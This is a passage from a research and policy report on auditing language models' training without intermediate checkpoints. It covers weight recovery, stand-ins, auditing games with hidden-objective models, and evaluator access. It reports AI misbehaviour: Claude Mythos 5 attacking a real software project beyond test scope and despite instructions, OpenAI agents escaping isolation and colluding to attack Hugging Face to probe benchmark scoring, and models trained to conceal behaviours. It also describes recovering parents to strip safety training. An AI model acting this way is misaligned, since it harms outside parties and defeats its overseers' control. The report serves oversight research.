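| Audit the final model alone | The final model, sometimes only through an API | Behaviours, but not their origin |
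| Replay one scenario | API access to several releases | Differences between releases |

### Rebuilding the parent

*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) shows that a parent model's exact weights can be recovered from several models fine-tuned from it. The method works only if the fine-tuning used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which limits the change in each weight matrix to a low-rank one, meaning a combination of a few simple parts. One fine-tuned model isn't enough, because subtracting any low-rank change from it gives a possible parent. With several models, the method searches for a single parent that differs from each of them by only a low-rank change.

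The researchers had the real parents, so they could measure the error directly. They tested the method on an image classifier, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the language model Mistral 7B. For Stable Diffusion and a Mistral model aligned with DPO, the method recovered the parent almost perfectly. Averaging the fine-tuned models instead worked poorly, and for the image classifier the average was far from the parent.

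Horwitz and colleagues presented this as a security problem, since anyone who recovers the parent also removes the safety training. They knew of no large language model whose developer had released several versions aligned with LoRA, and large developers usually change all the weights in post-training. Hobbyists publish many LoRA fine-tunes of released chat models, but an auditor can recover only the chat model from these, and already has it.

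Another approach is to try to restore the parent's behaviour without its weights. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model with 21 billion parameters. VentureBeat (2025) reported that Jack Morris, a researcher at Cornell Tech and Meta, used public web text to train a small update to the model, which then continued text as a base model would. Morris reasoned that most of what the model had learned in pretraining was still in its weights, so a small change might be enough to bring it out.

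The altered model still showed some effects of post-training. It sometimes acted like a polite chatbot when a prompt looked like a conversation with an assistant, and it could reason through problems in the original chat format. Morris said the work had "recovered the base model's *distribution* with some error" and did not claim to have recovered the weights. Without the real base model, nobody outside OpenAI can say how large the error is.

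A small error in such a model's probabilities could matter to an auditor who used it as a reference. Suppose the real checkpoint gave a certain flattering answer once in 1,000 responses, and the restored model gives it once in 100,000. A sample of 100 responses from each would probably contain no such answer, so the two would look the same. But the answer's log-probabilities under the two models differ by log(100), or about 4.6. With β at 0.1, this shifts its implicit reward by 0.46, most of the +0.6 margin in the earlier worked example. The restored model also learned from public web text, so its log-probabilities partly reflect that text and not whatever OpenAI used for pretraining.

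Researchers who had the original model for comparison have found that a repair can recover benchmark scores without restoring the original model. *HyperRepair* (2026) describes small add-on networks that restored fine-tuned models to 93.4% of their base models' average score on general benchmarks, while keeping 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' score in their special subjects. This is useful to users, but the repaired model combines the base model's general ability with the fine-tuned model's specialist skill, so it is not a copy of either.

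In *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, Yang (2026) used 14 pairs of base and derived models to try to undo the damage that further training does to a model's prediction of ordinary web text. Fixed corrections to the models' token scores recovered at most 36% of that damage. The same kind of correction recovered 29% of random simulated damage, so a partial recovery doesn't show that the correction reversed what training did.

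A developer that still has an earlier checkpoint can use it as a teacher to recover performance lost in later training, but an outside auditor without that checkpoint can't use this method. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) measured the overlap between a model's answers and the correct ones on a test in Indic languages, and found that another round of post-training cut the score from 50.4 to 17.7. Training the model to match the earlier checkpoint's next-token probabilities raised the score to 47.1, but its answers remained longer than the earlier checkpoint's, and the paper describes the result as "not a restoration".

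### Training a stand-in

If the missing checkpoint is an SFT model and its base model is public, the auditor can fine-tune the base model on public instruction data and use the result as a substitute reference. Rafailov and colleagues made a similar substitute by fine-tuning on preferred responses. The auditor's data should match whatever the developer has said about the original data, such as the share of safety prompts, and use the same chat format.

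An imperfect stand-in can still give the margin the right sign. In the earlier worked example, the lead for y₁ was +8 in the base model, −1 after SFT, and +5 in the final model. The margin has the right sign if the stand-in's lead is below +5, so the stand-in has to reproduce more than a third of SFT's nine-point change. If it reproduced two-thirds, its lead would be +2 and the margin would be +0.3, half the true value.

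Responses from the final model are easy to collect and resemble the developer's data, but training the stand-in on them also passes on the effects of the DPO or RL that the auditor wants to measure. The better the stand-in copies these responses, the closer its lead gets to +5 and the estimated margin to zero. The auditor could then conclude that the later training had no effect.

Evidence on how well stand-ins work is mostly indirect. A stand-in is at best a sibling of the missing checkpoint, and Huang and Cai found that a sibling of Tülu 3 8B was a much poorer guide to that model's behaviour than its own DPO checkpoint. The auditor can train several stand-ins on different public datasets and use them as alternative references. But they may all be wrong in the same way, because public instruction datasets have much in common and the developer's private data may be quite different.

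### Inferring the training data

A stand-in for the missing checkpoint would be more accurate if the auditor knew what the developer had trained on. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) look for public text that would have changed the original model in the same way as the unknown data.

Their method, called SELECT, starts with a large collection of text. For classification tasks, the final model labels each passage. SELECT then calculates how training on each passage would move the original model's weights, and chooses passages whose combined movement points towards the final model. Passages that score well separately can make a poor set. Suppose the real change was (3, 3). Two near-identical passages would each move the weights by (2, 0), and a third would move them by (0, 1.5). Either of the near-identical passages alone brings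 the weights closer to (3, 3) than the third does. But the two together move the weights by (4, 0), while one of them plus the third gives (2, 1.5), which is much closer to the right direction.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned models on known data, used SELECT to choose 1,000 Wikipedia passages, and retrained on those passages. The table gives accuracy for AG News, DBPedia and IMDB, which are classification tasks. For MSMARCO, a collection of web documents, it gives perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Lower perplexity is better.

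| Test | Random passages | Passages chosen by SELECT | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, four classes | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia, 14 classes | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB, two classes | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| MSMARCO, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| MSMARCO, Llama 3.2 1B | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

SELECT closed 64% of the gap between random passages and the real data on AG News, but only 33% on IMDB. On MSMARCO it closed more than three-quarters of the gap for both models. But for the 1-billion-parameter model, choosing the passages with the lowest perplexity did almost as well (2.63), so comparing the two sets of weights added little.

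A careless choice of stand-in might reduce accuracy. On AG News, a model trained on the random passages was almost 23 points less accurate than one trained on the real data, even though the final model had supplied the labels.

The passages SELECT chose had a similar effect to the real data but didn't resemble it much. Morris and colleagues used numerical representations of meaning to measure how far random passages and SELECT's passages were from the true MSMARCO documents. For both Llama models, the distance was 1.331 for random passages and 1.329 for SELECT's. An auditor could use the selected passages to train a stand-in, but shouldn't present them as a sample of what the developer used.

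SELECT needs the original model's weights, so it can't replace a missing parent checkpoint. If an auditor has only the base model, the passages SELECT chooses will reflect every post-training stage at once. The method also works better for ordinary fine-tuning on text than for RL, because web pages can't represent training on the model's own scored responses very well.

SELECT also tries to make up for missing checkpoints by creating artificial ones on a straight line between the original and final weights. This is a reasonable way to approximate gradients, but it doesn't recover a real intermediate checkpoint. In the earlier distance example, one stage moved the model 5 units and the next moved it 3 units in a perpendicular direction. The closest point on the straight line is about 2.6 units from the real checkpoint between the stages, compared with 3 units for the final model.

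### Auditing the final model alone

An auditor who only wants to know whether a model has a hidden behaviour may not need its parent. In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in how its responses were scored. Three of the four teams that looked for the objective found it (*AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In a separate game, teams with only black-box access failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Diff Mining later found useful clues in a model built for an auditing game, but only by comparing it with its parent.

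People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor and built 56 models for it to audit. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods.

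The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses in each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Writing many messages as the user | 53.2% |
| Continuing many supplied openings to a response | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
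| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Each used another model to write varied inputs for the agent. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. One behaviour the agent had to find was giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The agent rarely found it through chat, but when the audited model generated user messages, it wrote as people who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

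Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. But on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles a commercial one. Each learned one narrow behaviour, so a more diffuse problem could be harder to find.

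The scoring also overstates how well the agent would do as an auditor, because it doesn't penalize wrong guesses. An audit report with nine false findings out of ten would be of little use, so an auditor would have to confirm each guess with new prompts.

Success in AuditBench shows that an auditor can sometimes identify a behaviour, but it doesn't show that the auditor can tell where the behaviour came from. An auditing agent gets full credit for naming flattery whether the model learned it from conversations or documents. Sheshadri and colleagues also left Llama's existing quirks in place, so the agent could find a real problem that they had never trained into the model. An auditor would need the original Llama model to check whether the problem was already there.

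Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, uses a base model to look for signs of an intention in ordinary answers. The base model reads a response x after a description of an assistant with intention A, then after a description of one with intention B. The score is

Λ(x) = log P(x | A) − log P(x | B)

A positive score favours A, and adding the scores for several responses strengthens the evidence. In one test, Olmo 3 7B Instruct answered under a hidden instruction to act helpfully for now while secretly wanting to harm the user. Amram removed any answer that seemed suspicious. Using 30 of the remaining answers at a time, the Olmo 3 base model distinguished them from answers written without the instruction, with an AUC of 0.94. GPT-4.1, asked directly which instruction had produced the answers, scored 0.48, about chance.

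A base model from another family also worked. Qwen 2.5's base model scored 0.82 on the same Olmo answers, while its post-trained version scored 0.61. A mismatched base model distorts the result less here than it does as the reference for implicit reward, because both terms in Λ come from the same model. If Qwen assigns a phrase low probability under both descriptions, most of that effect cancels.

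The auditor has to suggest the intentions to test. With 30 answers and six possible instructions, the Olmo base model picked the right instruction 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Testing for a vague description such as "a hidden intention" mostly detected that the model had been given some instruction, including a harmless one to love owls. Amram also found that the scores overstated the evidence, so an auditor can't read them directly as probabilities.

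The main experiments put the intention in a prompt, but an alignment audit usually looks for one that came from training. Amram partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on the filtered answers and giving them no hidden instruction. The base model could identify which new models had learned from the secretly harmful model's answers (AUC 0.94), although they behaved no more harmfully than the others. The signal can therefore reveal something about a model's training data, but it doesn't show that the model has the intention or which stage the data came from.

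### Replaying one scenario on successive releases

Auditors can also give several releases the same task and see whether a problem becomes more or less common. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did this after an incident in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a cybersecurity test with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs.

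Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, resumed the task from a summary of the model's earlier work, with a simulator in place of the internet. They edited the summary to include more and more evidence that the target was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 edits. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

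This design is useful for auditors without checkpoints because it changes one part of the situation and keeps the model the same. It can show which information affects the model's behaviour, but not how training produced that effect.

The researchers then ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it didn't.

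| Model | Tried to deliver the code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

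Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 might have attacked more often if attacking had been easier, and an auditor who saw only the rates would miss this.

The drop from Mythos 5 to Anthropic's later models may not reflect better alignment, because the later models were much more likely to recognize the scenarios as alignment tests. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't say whether training had made the later models safer or better at spotting a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about the explanation.

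An auditor can't rule out test recognition by comparing only the runs in which a model doesn't mention a test, because the model may have recognized the test without saying so. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the purpose of the scenarios, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, far more often than it had mentioned one unprompted.

The researchers suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for completing tasks and so encouraged it to find excuses for continuing. They call their evidence indirect because they lacked information about the training. Running the same 100 scenarios on Mythos 5's checkpoints from before and after RL would at least show whether the behaviour grew at that stage. UK AISI has tested an unreleased snapshot before. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four models, including a pre-release version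 of Claude Opus 4.5, for sabotage of safety research, with no confirmed cases.

### Testing a workaround on a hidden checkpoint

An auditor can test a way of replacing a checkpoint just as they would test a substitute reference, by hiding a known checkpoint in an open lineage:

1. Choose an open lineage whose post-training resembles that of the model under audit, and have a colleague set aside one checkpoint.
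2. Write down the question, the measurements, and how large an error would change the answer.
3. Apply the workaround using only what would be available in the real audit. If the developer hasn't released its SFT data, the auditor can't use Olmo 3's either.
4. Take the same measurements with simple alternatives, such as the unaltered base model or the final model.
5. Measure the hidden checkpoint and calculate the error of each method.
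6. Repeat the test with other stages and other lineages.

Which measurement to use depends on what the auditor wants to learn. For a rebuilt model or a stand-in, the most useful measurement is usually the error in reward margins, along with the share of margins that have the right sign. For inferred training data, the auditor can compare the chosen text with both the real data and random text. Benchmark scores aren't enough, as the repaired models in *HyperRepair* show.

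For example, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured how far the outputs of several models, including OLMo 2, were from the probabilities they were supposed to follow, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible). A model that should simulate a fair coin but produces heads 80% of the time would score 0.3. OLMo 2 scored 0.236 as a base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RL.

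If the auditor hides the SFT checkpoint and guesses that its score is halfway between those of its neighbours, the guess is 0.324, only 0.003 too high. Doing the same for the DPO checkpoint gives a guess of 0.382, which is 0.029 too low, so the SFT test alone would make the method look more accurate than it is.

That error changes the conclusion about the stages. DPO added 0.090, almost three times the 0.031 that RL added, but the halfway guess gives each of them about 0.06. An auditor with only the base and final models would overestimate RL's effect even more, because dividing the total change equally among the three stages would give each 0.069, more than double the true value for RL.

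The same test can show whether a more elaborate method is worth the trouble. If a stand-in trained for a week estimates the DPO checkpoint's score with an error of 0.03, it is no more accurate than the halfway guess. An error of 0.01 would be an improvement, and small enough to show that DPO had a larger effect than RL in this lineage.

The auditor should report the range of errors across all lineages and stages, not just the average. If the errors run from 0.003 to 0.04, a difference of 0.02 between two stages of a closed model is too small to report. The error on the closed model could also be larger than any in the test, particularly if that model went through many rounds of post-training and the open lineages went through only three.

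## What access auditors get and how checkpoints can be shared privately

Since 2025, developers have shown outside evaluators more of their models and internal systems. But they rarely share the earlier checkpoints a finished model was trained from, so auditors need workarounds.

### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, usually publishes the terms of its work. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, along with a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought (its unedited written reasoning) (METR, 2026). METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post.

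Because METR had the final checkpoint, its results should describe the model OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, in 2025, however, METR received an earlier checkpoint a week before release, according to a copy of its report on Longterm Wiki. An evaluator given an earlier checkpoint can save the test inputs and repeat them on the released model for a small before-and-after comparison, but the evaluator also needs to know what training came in between.

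Evaluators often have little time. UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The paper also notes that starting earlier has a drawback, since the model may change a great deal before release. An auditor studying training would want both the early and released versions. UK AISI tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, which shows that Anthropic is willing to share an early version.

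For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how they used and monitored these models. The companies could remove non-public information about themselves but couldn't veto the report. They could also have withdrawn without anyone announcing it. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central, partly to preserve its working relationships.

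Some evaluators have worked inside AI companies. METR's *Updates* page lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which researchers attacked the systems that monitor each company's AI agents. Anthropic also gave METR (2026) an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

Developers have trusted outsiders with unreleased models and details of their defences. But METR describes access to single models, not to the sequence of checkpoints from their training. *Expanding External Access* found no sign, as of January 2026, that any outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. *Frontier AI Auditing* places the best current practice at the lowest of four levels of assurance, where auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them.

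### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they have to break into software using one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find out how the benchmark's scoring worked.

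METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on an outside inquiry into the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice. METR took no payment, though it accepted API credits and used about $400,000 worth.

METR and OpenAI agreed in advance on seven questions:

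- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- How did they work together?
- Did the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

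The investigators couldn't query the main model, an internal research model that made up about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators did have access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up the other 5%, and relied on it to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. They noticed several errors in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

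The investigators also had to check whether they had all the relevant records. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts it had selected, and later about 200 more. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack, but they could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It then shared many more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators estimated that the agents in this fuller set had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor who receives a selection of training records should run a similar check before drawing conclusions from them.

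OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, whereas METR's private report contained more than 100. METR says the report marks every other redaction that was important to its conclusions. One marked redaction concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. METR also admits that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, though it stands by its findings.

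One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed each other's instructions. Running a checkpoint from before that training in a simulation of the incident could test this explanation. If its agents ignored other agents' messages, the explanation would be more plausible. The investigators had no such checkpoint, and the question was outside the scope of their work.

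### What the law requires

Most of this access depended on the developer's consent. European rules come closest to requiring it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reports that, under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and that for monitoring after release, signatories must provide the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations. The paper infers that they probably have to provide checkpoints as well.

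That inference is weak for the checkpoints an alignment audit needs. A version with few safety mitigations shows what the released model might do without them, but the developer may have trained it on a separate branch, in which case it isn't an ancestor of the released model. The paper also classes checkpoints as black-box access, so even if its reading is right, an evaluator could only send them prompts. The AI Act itself lets the European Commission request access to a model to evaluate it. The Commission could try to obtain a checkpoint this way, but an independent auditor has no such power.

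California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain serious incidents. It doesn't require an outside audit or mention intermediate checkpoints. Its definition of a reportable incident is narrow, and Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face breach didn't trigger a mandatory report. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. It gives auditors no right to a model or its checkpoints.

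The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require audits of frontier developers. But auditors could demand checkpoints only if the final law, or the rules made under it, defined their access broadly enough to include checkpoints.

### How much a deeper view of one model is worth

When access is negotiable, both sides need to know which kinds are worth having. Goyal and colleagues quantified this in three simulated audits, each using a small neural network called a probe as the auditor and varying its access, data and computing power.

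The first audit estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups of people, using 1,650 small classifiers. Seeing more of a classifier's internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the quantity is a difference between average outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information. A developer who refused to show internals could make up for it by allowing more queries.

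In the second audit, the developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. A probe that saw only the final prediction had an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing. On average, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 and the last hidden layer a further 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added another 0.05, perhaps because it retains more information about the input.

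The third audit tested lie detection in four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one hidden layer and 100 example conversations gave an average AUC of 0.92, slightly better than 3,000 conversations with no hidden layers (0.90). Combining one hidden layer with 3,000 conversations raised it to 0.98, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on new kinds of lie, even with full access, and more access made the probes worse at detecting some kinds.

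These diminishing returns apply to looking deeper into a single finished model. Goyal and colleagues didn't test earlier checkpoints, and they leave access to weights and training data for later work. An auditor who already sees one hidden layer may therefore still learn a lot from a checkpoint. In the earlier example, where two opposite training runs ended with the same model, the activations would be identical in every layer, so an auditor could tell the runs apart only by their starting checkpoints.

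### Sharing a checkpoint without publishing it

Developers have commercial and security reasons to keep checkpoints secret, but an auditor can learn from one without taking a copy away.

| Arrangement | Analyses it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site access to weights | All comparisons of outputs, activations and weights | Few people, usually for a short time |
| Secure remote environment | The same, within its limits on software and exports | Can't protect a secret short enough to remember |
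| Interface for log-probabilities | Implicit rewards and reward margins | Covers only the responses the auditor submits |
| Tests run by the developer | Behaviour at every stage | The auditor has to trust the results |
| Cryptographic commitment | None by itself | Doesn't show that the file is the right one |

On-site access is the most flexible. An auditor with the weights of successive checkpoints could measure how much each training stage changed them, compare activations, or train a crosscoder to look for new features. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, at the developer's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Visits may be short, so the auditor should first get the whole analysis working on a model with public checkpoints, such as Olmo 3.

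In a secure remote environment, the auditor works from elsewhere on machines the developer controls. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party training run assessments* recommends limiting how much data can leave those machines. For example, a 70-billion-parameter model stored as 16-bit numbers takes up 140 gigabytes, so copying it out under a limit of 10 megabytes a day would take about 38 years. An auditor's charts and results would easily fit within that limit.

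The same limit protects text less well. Ten megabytes holds roughly 2.5 million tokens, so in 20 working days an auditor could export about 50 million tokens of the model's reasoning. A competitor might find that useful for training, so the limit on raw reasoning should be lower. No limit can protect a secret that fits in a sentence, such as a detail of the training algorithm. Apollo Research points out that developers have to rely on non-disclosure agreements to protect such secrets.

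Some remote systems use secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that even the machine's operator can't read. These could hide the auditor's test questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at once.

An auditor who wants only reward margins needs much less. For each pair of responses, the developer can return one number, the reference model's lead, which is the gap between its log-probabilities for the two responses. In the earlier worked example, that number would have corrected the auditor's estimate from −0.3 to +0.6.

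Log-probabilities can leak details of a model's size and architecture. Returning one rounded number per pair should leak far less than returning scores for every token. Rounding each lead to the nearest 0.1 would change a margin by at most 0.005 when β is 0.1, which is small compared with a margin of 0.6. The interface must score responses that the auditor supplies, including ones the model would almost never write. If the auditor has only an ordinary API for the released model, the developer must also return that model's lead.

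This interface wouldn't support comparing activations or running Diff Mining, which needs scores for the whole vocabulary. An auditor could interpret the numbers as rewards only if the developer trained with a KL penalty.

The developer can also run the auditor's tests. Apollo Research proposes that an evaluator send a fixed set of tests for the developer to run on its intermediate checkpoints, and argues that developers could start immediately. The tests can run while training continues, so they needn't delay a release. Apollo Research prefers API access to the checkpoints, because the evaluator can then follow up on surprising results.

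Developer-run tests can show when a behaviour appeared, but the auditor has to trust that the developer tested the right checkpoints and returned every response. If the tests include the released model, the auditor can check that part by repeating it through the public API, but this can't show that the results for earlier checkpoints are genuine. In Goyal and colleagues' second audit, for example, a probe that used only predictions couldn't detect substituted answers.

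Training data can stay with the developer too. The auditor writes instructions for a judge model, such as "score how far this response flatters the user", and the developer runs the judge over the data and returns the scores. Apollo Research expects that the auditor would need to see some raw examples to get the instructions right. It suggests limiting what the developer reveals by choosing two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave very differently, and sharing only the data used between them. The developer could also start with an older training run, whose details are less valuable to competitors.

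A cryptographic commitment lets an auditor verify later that a checkpoint has not been altered. When the developer saves the checkpoint, it computes a hash, a short string derived from the whole file, and gives the hash to the auditor. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights. Changing even one weight would produce a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. If the auditor later gains access to the checkpoint, they can recompute the hash and compare it with the one they received.

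If the developer commits to hashes of its checkpoints before it sees the auditor's prompts, it can't retrain a checkpoint to pass the tests. But a hash doesn't prove that the released model descends from the hashed checkpoint. The auditor can run the ancestry tests on both sets of weights, which would expose an unrelated model but probably not a sibling. The commitment is also useless if the developer deletes the checkpoint.

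A zero-knowledge proof would also show that a reported result came from the committed weights, without revealing them. In principle, an auditor could then trust the log-probabilities from an interface without seeing the checkpoint. *Expanding External Access* says these tools need to become more efficient on large computations before developers can use them reliably at scale.

### A specimen request

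This request is for an auditor who can use a released model through an API and wants to know which training stage caused it to flatter users. The items are ordered by their value relative to the burden on the developer, from highest to lowest.

1. List every checkpoint that passed from one training stage to the next, and name its parent or parents. Include merged models and any models that supplied training examples. For each preference or RL stage, name the reference model and give the KL coefficient, or state that there was none.
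2. Keep the weights, tokenizer and prompt format of each listed checkpoint for at least two years. Send a hash of every file before receiving the tests below.
3. Run the attached 500 prompts on every listed checkpoint and on the released model, using the same settings, and return all the responses.
4. For the attached 1,000 pairs of responses, return the lead under the reference model and under the model at the end of each preference or RL stage, rounded to the nearest 0.1. If a stage had no reference model, use the checkpoint it started from.
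5. Provide API access for 20 business days to the checkpoints just before and just after the stage in which flattery increased most.
6. Describe the training data and scoring method used between those two checkpoints. Run the attached judge instructions on the data, and return the scores with 200 examples chosen at random.
7. Let two auditors compare the weights and activations of those checkpoints, on site or in a secure remote environment.
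8. Repeat the stage without the data or scoring rule that seems responsible, and run the 500 prompts on the result.

The first item may take a developer only a few hours, and without it the auditor could misread everything that follows. The second is urgent because a deleted checkpoint can't be recovered, even if the developer later agrees to share it. In the third, 500 prompts are enough to detect a rise from 20% to 30%, a difference of nearly four standard errors. The eighth provides the best evidence of a cause but comes last because repeating an RL stage on a leading model could be very expensive.

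The auditor should also ask for the right to publish the request and the developer's answer to each item. METR had the right to describe the scope of its work at OpenAI, so readers of its report can see that nobody outside the company investigated how training produced the agents' behaviour.

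## Arguments for and against disclosing checkpoints

A developer can disclose a checkpoint by publishing it or by showing it to auditors. Publication lets anyone download and alter the weights, and the developer can't take them back. Disclosure to auditors gives a few named people access under a contract, usually on machines the developer controls. Some benefits come only from publication, and most objections to disclosure are much weaker when only auditors see the checkpoint.

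### Checking claims about training

Developers make claims about training that nobody can verify by testing the finished model. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research assess whether training had given its models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert action against their developers' intentions. Apollo can't assess this from the final model alone, because opposite rewards can produce the same model. In the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI promises Apollo selected training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of its interventions in training.

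Developers seem to accept this argument as it applies to auditors. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. OpenAI said in a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final release candidates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 that evaluators working inside the company would help assess "not just completed AI models but training pipelines and processes".

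Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the related argument that tests of a final checkpoint couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who waited for a release would have missed the internal research model behind most of the attack.

Sceptics reply that access doesn't make an auditor independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's pledge and argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. If this is right, the remedy is to publish more, so that others can repeat the tests, or to give auditors rights that a developer can't withdraw. Whether or not it is right, keeping the checkpoints secret would leave the claims about training unchecked.

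### Tracing a harm to a decision

Basdevant and colleagues include accountability and recourse among the benefits of openness. Suppose a chatbot praises a user's reckless investment plan and the user loses their savings. An investigator can test the released model and find that it agrees too readily. With checkpoints from each training stage, the investigator could also find that the problem appeared during preference training, and then ask who chose the preference data and whether anyone tested it for sycophancy.

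One objection is that checkpoints alone would be of limited use to an investigator. Basdevant and colleagues treat datasets, code and weights as separate components, and an investigator would need something from each. Blank and colleagues could attribute behavior to particular preference pairs in Olmo 3 only because they had the data and reran the stage with the labels swapped. But with checkpoints, the investigator could identify which stage's data to request. The investigator could do all of this in confidence, so this supports disclosure to auditors or regulators, and only weakly supports publication.

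### Reproducing research

Reproducibility depends on publishing checkpoints. When a model's checkpoints are public, anyone can check a finding about them, including people the developer would never have invited. LLM360, a project started in 2023 to release its models' data, training details and every saved checkpoint, argues that partial releases force other teams to rediscover what the developer already knew.

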